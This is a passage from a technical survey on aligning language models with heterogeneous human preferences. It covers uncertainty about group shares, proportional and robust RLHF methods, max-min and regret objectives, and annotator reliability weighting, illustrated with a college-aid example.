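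*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) considers all win probabilities within a fixed distance of the estimated ones. This single distance is meant to cover finite, noisy and heterogeneous data together. A developer who shrinks it as comparisons accumulate will end up ignoring the uncertainty about $h$, which the extra comparisons don't reduce. The method also allows for populations that can't exist. All three college-aid win probabilities equal $h$, but a large enough distance around 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 also includes 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. Describing uncertainty about the shares themselves avoids this.

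### Confidence intervals for rewards

Most published methods for measuring a reward model's uncertainty deal with estimation error. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares the common ones. The most popular is to train several reward models from different random starting points and use the mean and standard deviation of their rewards to set an upper and a lower limit for each reward. The highest plausible win probability for $a$ over $b$ comes from the upper limit for $a$ and the lower limit for $b$. In the comparison, model size and the choice of pretrained model affected the results most.

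Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive intervals that allow for differences between annotators. Everyone has the same reward function $r$, but an annotator with characteristics $z$ has a scale $k(z)$ that determines how reliably they choose the response with the higher reward:

$$P(a \succ b \mid z) = \sigma\big(k(z)\,[r(x,a) - r(x,b)]\big)$$

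The reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi(x,a)$ taken from a pretrained language model. Training alternates between updating the reward and updating the scale. With $n$ comparisons, the 95% interval for a reward is

$$\hat r(x,a) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\phi^\top S\,\phi}{n}}$$

where $S$ is an estimated covariance matrix that allows for the scale also being unknown. In simulations, intervals for the reward's parameters contained the true value about 95% of the time, and their average length fell from 2.55 with 200 comparisons to 1.26 with 600.

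Liu and colleagues then fitted the model to 42,306 pairs from PRISM and compared answers from two language models. For one prompt, the estimated rewards were 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, which included zero, so they called it a tie. For another, the rewards were 1.445 and −0.101, and the interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71, a clear win for the first answer. They also chose among many candidate answers by the lower end of each interval instead of by the estimated reward. A separate reward model scored the answers chosen by the lower end higher in 17 of 20 settings, by about 3% at most.

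These intervals cover only estimation error. They shrink towards zero width as $n$ grows, and their formula contains no population share. They may be too narrow even for estimation error, because the calculation treats the pairs as independent when PRISM's 1,500 participants each supplied about 28 of them.

The model also cannot represent two groups that want different things. Suppose the college-aid annotators make occasional mistakes and the company sets the high-income scale to 1. Low-income annotators rank the responses in the opposite order, so the best fit gives them a negative scale. Liu and colleagues interpret a negative scale as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". More data would narrow the intervals around the high-income reward.

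### Four ways to describe an unknown share

| Description | Example for the high-income share | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 60% | How wrong it could be |
| Prior distribution | Mean of 60%, standard deviation of 15 points | How much of its shape rests on evidence |
| Interval or other set | Between 42% and 72% | Which values are more likely |
| Ball | Within 7 points of a survey's 60% | Any error not used to set the radius |

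Post-stratification needs only a point estimate of the group shares, whereas a prior gives a probability to every possible set of shares. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_g$ for each group and a density proportional to $\prod_g q_g^{\alpha_g - 1}$. The average share of group $g$ is $\alpha_g / \sum_l \alpha_l$. If the company sets the parameters to 6 for high-income users and 4 for low-income users, it starts as if it had seen six high-income users and four low-income ones. If it then surveys 30 randomly chosen users and 21 are high-income, the parameters become 27 and 13, and the average high-income share rises from 60% to 67.5%.

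A company can represent its uncertainty about group shares as a set containing every combination of shares it considers possible. A ball is a set containing every combination within some distance of a reference combination. Khalaf and colleagues use both in their work on maximal lotteries, because a lottery based on estimated shares can do badly if the true shares differ.

The radius of a ball can come from sampling theory. *Welfare at Risk* (2025), on evaluating policies, treats sample shares or survey weights as a best guess and considers every $q$ that satisfies

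$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_g \frac{(q_g - s_g)^2}{s_g} \le \rho$$

where $s_g$ now stands for the reference shares. With $K$ groups and a sample of $n$ people, setting $\rho$ to the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, divided by $2n$, makes the ball contain the true shares about 95% of the time. If 120 of 200 randomly surveyed users are high-income, the ball runs from 53% to 67%, which is the ordinary 95% confidence interval.

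The formula doesn't work if the sample comes from the wrong population. Suppose the company centres the ball on its annotator pool, with 800 high-income people among 1,000 annotators. The ball covers high-income shares from 77.5% to 82.5%, which excludes the users' true share of 60%. The radius would have to be about 65 times as large to include it, and the company couldn't learn this from the comparisons. If the pool had no low-income annotators, a ball of this kind would exclude every population with low-income users, whatever its radius.

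### When only the average share matters

For a developer who wants to maximise average utility, the spread of a prior makes no difference to the choice. Average utility is a weighted sum of the shares, so its expected value under a prior is

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_g q_g\,u_g(a)\Big] = \sum_g \mathbb{E}[q_g]\,u_g(a)$$

Only the average of each share appears on the right, so a company that is certain $h$ is 0.6 and one that thinks $h$ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9 should both choose the brief mention, with an expected average utility of 0.72. The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't change this, since the penalty doesn't involve the shares.

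Averaging the groups' shares and values separately requires uncertainty about the shares to be unrelated to uncertainty about the values. A mixture model estimates both from the same choices, and a large group with mild preferences might fit those choices as well as a small group with strong ones. In that case, the developer should average over complete fitted models.

The spread does matter for rules that aren't linear in the shares. Suppose the company thinks there is a 75% chance that all its users are high-income and a 25% chance that only a fifth are. The average of $h$ is 0.8, so "omit" has the highest expected average utility, 0.80 against 0.76 for the brief mention. But if only a fifth of users are high-income, the average utility of "omit" is only 0.2. The brief mention never falls below 0.64, so a company wanting to limit the risk of a very low average would choose it.

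The spread also determines whether a survey is worthwhile. If $h$ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, a company that learned the true value would choose the full explanation in one case and "omit" in the other, raising its expected average utility from 0.72 to 0.80. With the Dirichlet parameters of 6 and 4, knowing $h$ exactly would add only about 0.01, because there is a 79% chance that the brief mention is already the best choice. If $h$ is known to be between 42% and 72%, a survey would add nothing, because the brief mention is best throughout that range.

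### Priors or sets

With a prior over group shares, the developer can always reach a decision. The developer can base the prior on weak evidence, such as the income split among a similar product's users, and update it as better evidence arrives. The developer can also use the prior to estimate what a survey would be worth before paying for it.

The main objection is that data may never correct a bad prior. If the comparisons can't distinguish two sets of group shares, collecting more of them won't change how likely the developer considers one set relative to the other. Two developers with different priors could therefore train different assistants from the same unlimited data.

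There is also no obviously neutral prior. If a Dirichlet prior gives each of the two income groups a parameter of 1, the high-income share averages 50%. If the company divides high-income users into four age bands and gives each band and the low-income group a parameter of 1, the average rises to 80%. This changes the choice from the brief mention to "omit", although the company has learned nothing about its users.

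Using a set of possible group shares avoids the need to invent probabilities for them. Suppose the company has income records for the 70% of users with accounts, 60% of whom are high-income, and knows nothing about the rest. Then $h$ is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% if none of the other users are high-income, and 72% if all of them are. The company can choose the brief mention without guessing who the other users are.

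*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which a researcher trusts one team's observations and makes no assumptions about another's. It evaluates each decision by its worst result over a set of plausible distributions, which can range from a single trusted model to every possible distribution. The paper connects this approach to the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989). Halpern and colleagues apply the same idea to values, judging a policy by its worst loss over all the reward profiles that could have produced the observed win probabilities.

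Extra assumptions can narrow the set of possible group shares, and the developer can show how much each one narrows it. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) derives the population proportions that are possible when people's errors are symmetric, then the smaller set that remains if errors are also independent of preferences. A reader who doubts the second assumption can use the wider set.

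A set of possible values doesn't determine the decision when the best choice changes within the set. If $h$ could be anywhere from 42% to 90%, either the brief mention or "omit" could be best. The company could pick the response with the better worst case, which is the brief mention (0.68, against 0.42 for "omit"). But it would make the same choice even if it had good evidence that $h$ was close to 90%, because the worst case depends on only one end of the range.

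A prior over group shares is better when a developer has data on a comparable population, and a set of possible shares is better when records or logic limit what the shares can be. Before choosing, a developer can check whether the two would lead to different decisions.

### Reporting where the choice changes

For average utility and two groups, this check takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose high-income users prefer $a$ to $b$ and low-income users prefer $b$ to $a$. The high-income share at which the two responses tie is

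$$h^* = \frac{u_L(b) - u_L(a)}{\big[u_H(a) - u_H(b)\big] + \big[u_L(b) - u_L(a)\big]}$$

where $u_H$ and $u_L$ are the two groups' values. The numerator is what low-income users lose if the assistant gives $a$ instead of $b$, and the denominator adds what high-income users gain. For "omit" and the brief mention, $h^*$ is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6) = 75%. For the brief mention and the full explanation, it is 0.4/(0.8 + 0.4), or one third.

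The company could then report: "The brief mention has the highest average utility if between 33% and 75% of users are high-income. We estimate 60%." Readers with a different estimate can see whether it would change the answer. The report should also state how much average utility would be lost if the estimate is wrong, because the loss can be small even when the best option changes. If 80% of users are high-income, the brief mention's average utility is only 0.04 below that of "omit", and at 90% it is 0.12 below.

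With more than two groups, $a$ and $b$ tie where $\sum_g q_g [u_g(a) - u_g(b)] = 0$, which is a line or plane instead of a single share. If linear constraints define the set of possible shares, a linear programme can find the smallest value of this sum for each rival $b$. If the smallest value is positive for every rival, $a$ is best throughout the set. Varying one share at a time is simpler but can miss cases where several small changes together reverse the choice.

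A real assistant answers many prompts, so the company could calculate the switching shares for a sample of them and report what fraction of those prompts have a switching share inside the plausible range. Better information about users would help with that fraction.

The switching shares are only as accurate as the values used to calculate them. In the earlier case where low-income annotators made larger errors, the upper switching share fell to 60%, the company's best guess. The report should therefore give the range of switching shares under different assumptions about how the groups' values compare.

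### Finding possible shares from anonymous comparisons

The income records above came from outside the preference data. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang et al., 2025) shows that anonymous comparisons also limit the possible group shares, if each group consists of the people with the same favourite response. The paper assumes that each person has a fixed ranking and always follows it.

Write $s(k)$ for the share of annotators whose favourite is response $k$. A set of shares is feasible if each group could have its own win probabilities $P_k$, derived from some mixture of rankings, such that

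$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_k s(k)\,P_k(a \succ b) \quad\text{and}\quad P_k(k \succ b) = 1 \text{ for every other response } b$$

The feasible set contains all the group shares that meet two conditions. The groups must add up to the observed data, and each group must always choose its favourite.

Calculating this set exactly is hard when there are many responses, but the second condition gives a simple limit. Everyone whose favourite is $a$ chooses it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed the probability that $a$ beats any particular opponent. The tightest limit comes from the opponent against which $a$ does worst:

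$$s(a) \le \bar s(a) = \min_{b \ne a} P(a \succ b)$$

In the college-aid pool, the lowest win probability is 0.8 for "omit" and 0.2 for each of the other two responses. The company therefore knows, without any annotator codes, that "omit" is the favourite of at most 80% of its annotators and that each of the other two is the favourite of at most 20%. Since the shares must add up to 100%, "omit" is the favourite of at least 60%.

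In this example the limits describe the feasible set exactly. The set is a triangle with corners at (80%, 0%, 20%), (60%, 20%, 20%) and (80%, 20%, 0%), where each triple lists the shares for "omit", the brief mention and the full explanation, in that order. The first two corners are the populations that earlier produced the same win probabilities. In general, the limits can also allow combinations of shares that no mixture of consistent rankings could produce.

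### A policy in proportion to the limits

The ideal behind the method is to give each response as often as people favour it. Social choice theorists call this random dictatorship, because it amounts to drawing one person at random and giving that person's favourite. Because win probabilities don't determine those shares, Kim and colleagues instead make each response's probability proportional to its limit:

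$$\pi(a) = \frac{\bar s(a)}{\sum_b \bar s(b)}$$

The college-aid limits add up to 1.2, so the assistant would omit the grant with probability 0.67 and give each of the other responses with probability 0.17.

Because no share exceeds its limit, the policy gives every response a probability of at least $1/\sum_b \bar s(b)$ times the share of people who favour it. For the company this factor is 1/1.2, or 83%. If 20% of annotators favour the full explanation, the assistant gives it at least 16.7% of the time. The company can calculate this guarantee from the win probabilities alone. With two responses, the limits are the win probabilities, so the policy matches the shares exactly.

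The guarantee gets weaker with more responses. In simulated populations of 1,000 people ranking 20 responses, it averaged 34%. With $M$ responses, no method based on win probabilities can guarantee more than $2/M$ for every population. To see why, suppose that every comparison splits evenly. The data give no reason to favour any response, so the safest policy gives each one a probability of $1/M$. But half the population might rank one response first and the other half rank it last. That response would have a 50% share but receive a probability of only $1/M$, which is $2/M$ of its share.

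The policy respects unanimity, since a response that everyone ranks below the same other response has a limit of zero. Moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.

### Limits on manipulation

A group of annotators might lie about its preferences to gain influence, and under the Borda rule this can decide the outcome. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, 30% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Response A wins. If the 45% pretend to like A least, their favourite, B, wins instead.

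Under the proportional policy, the most that the group favouring $a$ can get for its favourite by lying is

$$\pi'(a) \le \frac{\bar s(a)}{\bar s(a) + 1 - s(a)} \le \frac{1 + s(a)}{2}$$

The last expression is a loose worst-case bound. For the college-aid annotators who favour the full explanation, whose share and limit are both 0.2, the tighter bound is also 0.2. They can reach it by claiming to prefer "omit" to the brief mention. Everyone then ranks "omit" above the brief mention, so the brief mention's limit drops to zero and the full explanation rises from 16.7% to 20%.

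This lie would hurt low-income users, because the brief mention is worth 0.6 to them and losing it lowers their average value from 0.27 to 0.20. Kim and colleagues measure a group's success only by the probability of its favourite, which can rise while the group becomes worse off.

### What proportionality costs

Giving every favourite response its share can produce low average utility. If the company used its income records to weight the comparisons so that high-income people counted for 60%, the limits would be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and the policy would give the three responses 43%, 29% and 29% of the time. Average utility would be 0.58. Always giving the brief mention, which is nobody's favourite, would achieve 0.72.

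*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that random dictatorship's worst-case loss of average utility can grow in proportion to the number of options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* identifies one cause, which is that the rule can carry out a majority's weak preferences even when this causes large losses for a minority. On that paper's four datasets, the loss was smaller where majorities were larger on average.

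The proportions also determine how often each response is given, regardless of who asks. Under the unweighted policy, a low-income student who asks about paying for college would get an answer that omits the grant 67% of the time. Proportionality works better for questions where varied answers have some value, such as requests for film recommendations, than for questions where a user needs one particular fact.

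It also conflicts with always choosing a response that beats every other by majority. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, a majority rule gives it every time, and the other 49% get nothing. No policy can satisfy both principles, so Kim and colleagues add a parameter $c$ that moves between them:

$$\pi(a) \propto \bar s(a)\,\exp\big(c\,\bar s(a)\big)$$

At $c = 0$ this is the proportional policy. As $c$ grows, it approaches always choosing the response with the highest limit. A majority winner always has the highest limit, because its limit is above 0.5 and every other response loses to it and so has a limit below 0.5. For the college-aid company, $c = 2$ would raise the probability of "omit" from 67% to 87%.

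### Results on films and language models

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings. They sampled 100,000 comparisons and measured how often each policy's choice beat a film chosen at random. They also measured representation, the smallest ratio, across films, of the probability that the policy chose a film to the share of people who favoured it.

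The proportional policy won 60% of these comparisons, compared with 78% for standard reward training and 77% for Nash learning. Its representation score was 0.49, and the other two scored zero. Raising $c$ increased its win rate to 78% and reduced its representation score to zero. At $c = 1$, lying gained a group less than 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 6.1 points under standard training and 1.2 under Nash learning.

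The limits averaged 0.19, nearly four times the average share, which must be 0.05 among 20 films. Kim and colleagues nonetheless describe the limits as meaningfully tight.

They also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Their method first learns which opponent each response does worst against, then fits the assistant to the resulting limits. In a colour test, 1,000 simulated people ranked 10 colours. In two other tests, 80% of simulated users wanted one kind of answer and 20% wanted another. GPT-4.1 generated the answers in those tests and classified the results. Win rates are against the model before fine-tuning.

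| Test | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, DPO | Representation, proportional | Representation, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour | 61.6% | 85.7% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Simple or expert answers | 76.1% | 77.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Friendly or unfriendly answers | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The proportional method had the lower win rate and the higher representation score in every test, but the trade-off was steep only for colours. The representation scores are far below 1, the value the theory guarantees for two kinds of answer. In the expertise test, one group received only about a seventh of its share. Kim and colleagues say noise in GPT-4.1's classifications obscured the trade-off, and they present these results as initial evidence that the method can scale.

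### What the limits assume

The limits can fail if annotators make mistakes. Suppose 80% of annotators favour "omit" but everyone answers wrongly 10% of the time. "Omit" then wins 74% of its comparisons, so its limit is 0.74, below the true share of 0.8. Small samples cause a similar problem, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low.

Near-duplicate responses can also distort the policy. If the company's language model writes ten versions of an answer that omits the grant, and annotators choose randomly among them, each version has a limit of 0.5. The ten limits add up to 5, compared with 0.2 for each of the other responses, so the assistant omits the grant 93% of the time instead of 67%.

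The method counts only favourites, and Kim and colleagues leave lower-ranked preferences to future work. A stronger standard would protect people who agree on several good responses but not on which is best. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) examines such a standard for choosing a set of $k$ options. If more than $\ell/(k+1)$ of users rank a particular collection of options above all the rest, the chosen set must include at least $\ell$ of those options, or the whole collection if it has fewer than $\ell$. The paper proves that even unlimited rankings of $k$ options at a time are not enough to verify whether a set meets this standard.

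Finally, the limits describe the annotator pool, not the target population, so the college-aid limits of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 would stay the same even if every user were low-income.

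## Training a reward model that withstands wrong group shares and unreliable annotators

If the college-aid company can't determine its users' income split, it can use distributionally robust training. The developer specifies a set of possible populations and trains the model to do as well as possible on whichever one gives the worst result. This method doesn't correct errors in each group's estimated loss or value, so careless, biased or dishonest annotators can still skew the outcome.

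### The worst case over a set of shares

Write $Q$ for the set of possible group shares and $L_g(r)$ for the average Bradley–Terry loss of reward $r$ on group $g$'s comparisons. Ordinary weighted training minimises the loss for one assumed set of shares. Robust training minimises the highest loss over the whole set:

$$\min_r \; \max_{q \in Q} \; \sum_g q_g\, L_g(r)$$

A developer who already has a separate reward for each group can apply the same idea to outcomes, by choosing the policy $\pi$ whose lowest average utility over the set is highest:

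$$\max_\pi \; \min_{q \in Q} \; \sum_g q_g\, u_g(\pi)$$

If $Q$ contains every possible combination of group shares, the worst population consists entirely of the worst-off group, and optimising for that population is the max-min rule. *MPO* (2025) describes the same link starting from a weighted objective, which becomes the max-min objective when minimised over all possible weights.

Judging a response by its worst case can make it look bad because of a population in which every response does badly. Min-max regret corrects for this by comparing each response with the best one available at the same group shares. A response's regret is the average utility lost by choosing it instead of that best one, and the rule picks the response whose highest regret over the set of shares considered is lowest.

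The table gives both measures for two ranges of the high-income share $h$.

| Response | Lowest average utility, $h$ from 50% to 85% | Highest regret, same range | Lowest average utility, $h$ from 76% to 84% | Highest regret, same range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Brief mention | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.752 | 0.072 |
| Full explanation | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.68 |

The brief mention does better on both measures over the wide range, while "omit" does better on both over the narrow range, although only by 0.008 on the first. Both ranges include 80%, so the result depends on how wide the range is.

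If the assistant may vary its answers, the company can reduce regret further. Over the wide range, omitting the grant in 29% of answers and mentioning it briefly in the rest lowers the highest regret from 0.08 to 0.057. Varying the answers doesn't improve the lowest average utility, which always occurs at $h = 50\%$, where the brief mention is best.

For a ball around reference shares $s$, of the kind that sampling theory provides, the worst case has a simple form. As long as the ball is small enough that no share reaches zero, the lowest average utility of response $a$ is

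$$U_s(a) - \sqrt{2\rho\, \mathrm{Var}_s(a)}$$

where $\rho$ sets the radius and $\mathrm{Var}_s(a)$ is the variance of the groups' values for $a$. A response therefore loses points for dividing the groups. With the survey of 200 users, "omit" drops from 0.60 to 0.53 and the brief mention only from 0.72 to 0.71. In reward-model training the sign changes, so the developer minimises the average loss plus a penalty on the spread of the groups' losses.

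Robust training doesn't help if the ball excludes the true shares, as the ball around the 1,000 annotators' shares did. "Omit" has the better worst case in that ball, 0.775 against 0.755, so the company would still choose the wrong response for a user population that is 60% high-income.

### The group-robust algorithm

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, give an algorithm for the case where $Q$ contains all possible shares. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, which now usually refers to an unrelated reinforcement-learning method.) Their version trains an assistant directly with DPO, but the same steps work for a reward model:

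1. Give each group a starting weight $\alpha_g$.
2. Draw a comparison at random from the dataset and note which group $g$ made it.
3. Compute the loss on that comparison and multiply it by $N/N_g$, the size of the dataset divided by the number of comparisons from that group, so that small groups are not at a disadvantage.
4. Multiply $\alpha_g$ by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
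5. Update the model on that comparison, with the size of the update multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.
6. Return to step 2.

A group whose loss stays high gains weight until the model serves it better. For a narrower set of shares, the developer would add a step that moves the weights back to the nearest point in the set whenever they leave it. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the average of the models over $T$ steps approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof requires a convex loss, which a developer gets by training only the final layer.

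A simplified version for the college-aid company uses only the comparisons of "omit" with the full explanation, starts with weights of 80% for high-income annotators and 20% for low-income annotators, and refits the reward completely in each round. The first reward gap is 1.39, which gives high-income annotators a loss of 0.22 and low-income annotators a loss of 1.61. With $\eta = 0.5$, the high-income weight falls to 67%, then 59%, then 54%. As it approaches 50%, the reward gap shrinks to zero and both groups' losses approach 0.69.

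That is the lowest worst-group loss any single reward can achieve here, but the reward model gives the responses equal scores, so an assistant trained on it would behave like the starting model. If the starting model omits the grant 90% of the time and mentions it briefly the other 10%, low-income users receive an average value of 0.06.

### Poor predictions and poor outcomes

A low worst-group loss means that the reward model doesn't predict any group's choices too badly, but it doesn't guarantee that any group gets good answers.

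The two aims can lead to different responses. Suppose the company believes $h$ is between 60% and 90%. When two groups have opposite rankings, robust training on the loss fits the most evenly divided population in the set, because that population is the hardest to predict. The reward model therefore learns the rewards for $h = 60\%$ and ranks "omit" first. Robust training on average utility would choose the brief mention, whose lowest average over this range is 0.72, compared with 0.60 for "omit".

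Ramesh and colleagues avoid this conflict by adding each person's group to the prompt, so the assistant can answer each group differently and help one without harming the others. They prove that the best policy for the worst-off group is then the same as the ordinary best policy, and robustness matters only because training is imperfect. The college-aid company can't use this solution because it doesn't know who is asking.

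In their main experiment, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on opinion-poll answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. They treated each country's most common answer as the preferred response and a random other answer as the rejected one. Averaged over five runs, the robust method had lower worst-country loss and higher worst-country accuracy than the ordinary method.

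The two countries that gained weight were the ones the model had predicted worst before this stage of training. If the group numbers follow the order in which the countries appear, these were Egypt and Japan. They have two of the three largest datasets, so weighting each country by the inverse of its dataset size would have reduced their influence. In simulations with two groups, the robust method had its clearest advantage over inverse-size weighting when the groups differed in their preferences as well as in size. Ramesh and colleagues say the robust method offers little benefit when groups have equal amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

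### When the noisiest group takes all the weight

A group can have a high loss because the model serves it badly or because its choices are unpredictable. The algorithm raises the group's weight in both cases, but more weight can help only in the first.

Suppose that high-income annotators make occasional mistakes and choose "omit" over the full explanation 95% of the time, while a second group clicks at random. The random group's loss is lowest, at 0.69, when both responses get the same reward. Minimising the higher of the two groups' losses therefore makes the rewards equal, so the reward model doesn't reflect the high-income group's clear preference.

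The remedy is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss achievable for that group, $b_g$, and train on the excess:

$$\min_r \; \max_{q \in Q} \; \sum_g q_g \big[L_g(r) - b_g\big]$$

Here $b_g$ is 0.20 for the high-income annotators and 0.69 for the random group. The two excess losses are equal at a gap of 1.10, which predicts that "omit" wins 75% of the time. The random group still lowers the prediction from 95%, but it can't cancel the preference altogether.

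A developer can estimate $b_g$ by training a separate reward model on each group and measuring its loss on held-out comparisons. For a small group, that model will be poor and the estimate too high, which makes the group seem better served than it is. Starting each group's model from one trained on everyone reduces this error. A high $b_g$ can also result from real disagreement within the group, for example between younger and older members, so the developer should check whether each member chooses consistently before treating their choices as noise.

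Subtracting $b_g$ does not help when groups have firm but opposite preferences. Both income groups in the original example have a lowest achievable loss of zero, so the robust reward is still flat.

### Protecting the worst-off group's outcomes

To protect outcomes, the developer needs a reward for each group and a policy that balances them. With the values in the original table, always giving the brief mention leaves the worse-off group with 0.6. A mixed policy that mentions the grant briefly five times in six and otherwise explains it in full gives both groups 0.67, which is the most any policy can give the worse-off group.

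*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains towards this kind of policy. It first sorts annotators into groups, using a version of EM that assigns each person to exactly one group, and fits a reward to each group. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

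The first experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, and film reviews. Of the simulated annotators, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward produced reviews that were positive but not short, while the max-min version produced reviews that were both. These two preferences are compatible, so the test is easier than one in which groups want opposite things.

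The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 simulated annotators with different preferences. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. At a ratio of ten to one, that accuracy fell to 42.0%, worse than guessing. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original model, first by the first group's standards and then by the second's.

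| Method | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, ratio of 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The minority gains 10 to 15 points over the bottom row. However, the max-min rewards appear to come from equal groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison, where the second group's advantage is 2 to 8 points. Chakraborty and colleagues used only 50 test prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. All three pairs show a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

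Max-min has the weakness that the argument for averaging exposed, since adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group counts as worst off. The min-max regret method of Chidambaram and colleagues removes it by measuring each group's shortfall from the assistant trained for that group alone:

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k]$$

Any constant added to $r_k$ cancels. The developer then looks for the policy with the lowest worst-group regret. In the college-aid example, both groups value their favourite response at 1, so regret is 1 minus utility and the best policy is the same five-to-one mixture.

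Computing all the regrets exactly would mean keeping every group's assistant in memory and constantly generating new text, so Chidambaram and colleagues use a lighter approximation. They weight each annotator's comparisons based on the current weights of the groups the annotator probably belongs to. They train the assistant on a few batches of these weighted comparisons, then increase the weights of the groups with the highest regret for the next round.

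They tested the method in 2025 on the simulated poll respondents and personality types from their EM experiments. On the poll data, the worst group's regret was 1.73, against 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for drawing at random from the groups' assistants. On the personality data, it was 3.44, against 4.14 for DPO and 6.26 for the random draw. These regrets are calculated from the rewards and groups that EM inferred, so they do not show how satisfied the true groups would be. Three of the four inferred poll groups had zero regret. This can happen because each group's own assistant also had to stay close to the starting model, so a policy that moves further from that model can earn more reward.

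Regret still requires the groups' values to be on a shared scale. In the earlier case where larger errors halved the low-income group's estimated values, the best policy would no longer give the full explanation. Regret can also depend on a response that would not be chosen. Suppose the company considers a fourth answer, worth 2 to high-income users and −2 to low-income users. The high-income group's regret for every other response rises by 1. If the assistant must always give the same response, "omit" is now the best choice, with a worst-group regret of 1 compared with 1.2 for the brief mention. The fourth answer affects this comparison even though it is the worst option, with a worst-group regret of 3.

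### When a tiny group controls the outcome

The max-min rule ignores how large each group is. If only 1% of users were low-income, it would still select the five-to-one mixture, which gives everyone a utility of 0.67, even though "omit" would give an average of 0.99. An egalitarian can accept the lower average when the minority stands to lose a grant, but few would accept it for every preference that 1% of people hold.

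Estimation error makes the problem worse. Suppose a response is worth exactly 0.7 to each of ten groups, and the company estimates each value with a standard error of 0.1. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 0.55, and the rule will treat that group as badly served. Small groups have the largest errors, so they will most often appear to be the worst off. An inferred group that is really a handful of careless annotators could control the whole policy.

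Limiting the range of possible shares reduces this power. If the company is confident that low-income users make up no more than 5% of the population, no training step needs to give them more weight than that. Ramesh and colleagues suggest a parameter that balances worst-case against average performance. Mixing the two in fixed proportions also limits the shares. If the company puts 70% of the weight on an average that counts high-income and low-income users 80:20, and 30% on whichever group is worst off, it in effect allows the high-income share to range from 56% to 86%. The company can defend its choice more easily by stating this range than by giving an unexplained parameter.

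The company can also move uncertain estimates for small groups towards the average for similar groups, as multilevel regression does, but this may understate real harm to a group with unusual needs. When the stakes are high, recruiting more people from the group that appears to fare worst is safer than trusting the estimate or adjusting it in this way.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

Robust weights on groups assume that the choices within each group mean something. Developers therefore often try to give reliable annotators more influence. The classic method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. In its simplest form, every comparison has a correct answer, and annotator $i$ gives it with probability $\rho_i$. The developer starts from the majority's answers, estimates how often each annotator matches them, recomputes the answers with the better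 annotators counting more, and repeats. An annotator's vote gets the weight

$$w_i = \log\frac{\rho_i}{1-\rho_i}$$

so someone who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2 and someone who guesses has a weight of zero.

This works well for questions with one right answer, such as whether a response gives the correct application deadline. It fails badly for preferences. If ten college-aid annotators judge each pair and eight are high-income, the majority always chooses the response that says less about the grant. The method would estimate an accuracy of 100% for high-income annotators and 0% for low-income annotators. With accuracies capped at 95% and 5%, their votes would get weights of 2.9 and −2.9, so a low-income vote for the full explanation would count as evidence for omitting the grant.

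The damage is harder to notice when groups agree about most things. Suppose one pair in ten concerns aid, everyone has the same preferences on the rest, and everyone makes mistakes 1% of the time. Low-income annotators would match the majority on about 89% of pairs and get a weight of 2.1, compared with 4.6 for high-income annotators. They would look slightly careless, and their votes would count less than half as much as those of high-income annotators on aid, the one topic where the groups disagree.

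Repeated questions offer a measure of reliability that doesn't depend on the majority. If an annotator has a firm preference but gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, independently each time, two answers to the same question conflict with probability $c = 2e(1-e)$. Solving for the error rate gives

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1-2c}}{2}$$

An annotator who contradicts themselves on 18% of repeated pairs has an error rate of 10%, and one who clicks at random has an error rate of 50%. Low-income annotators with firm preferences have an error rate of zero, no matter how often they disagree with other annotators.

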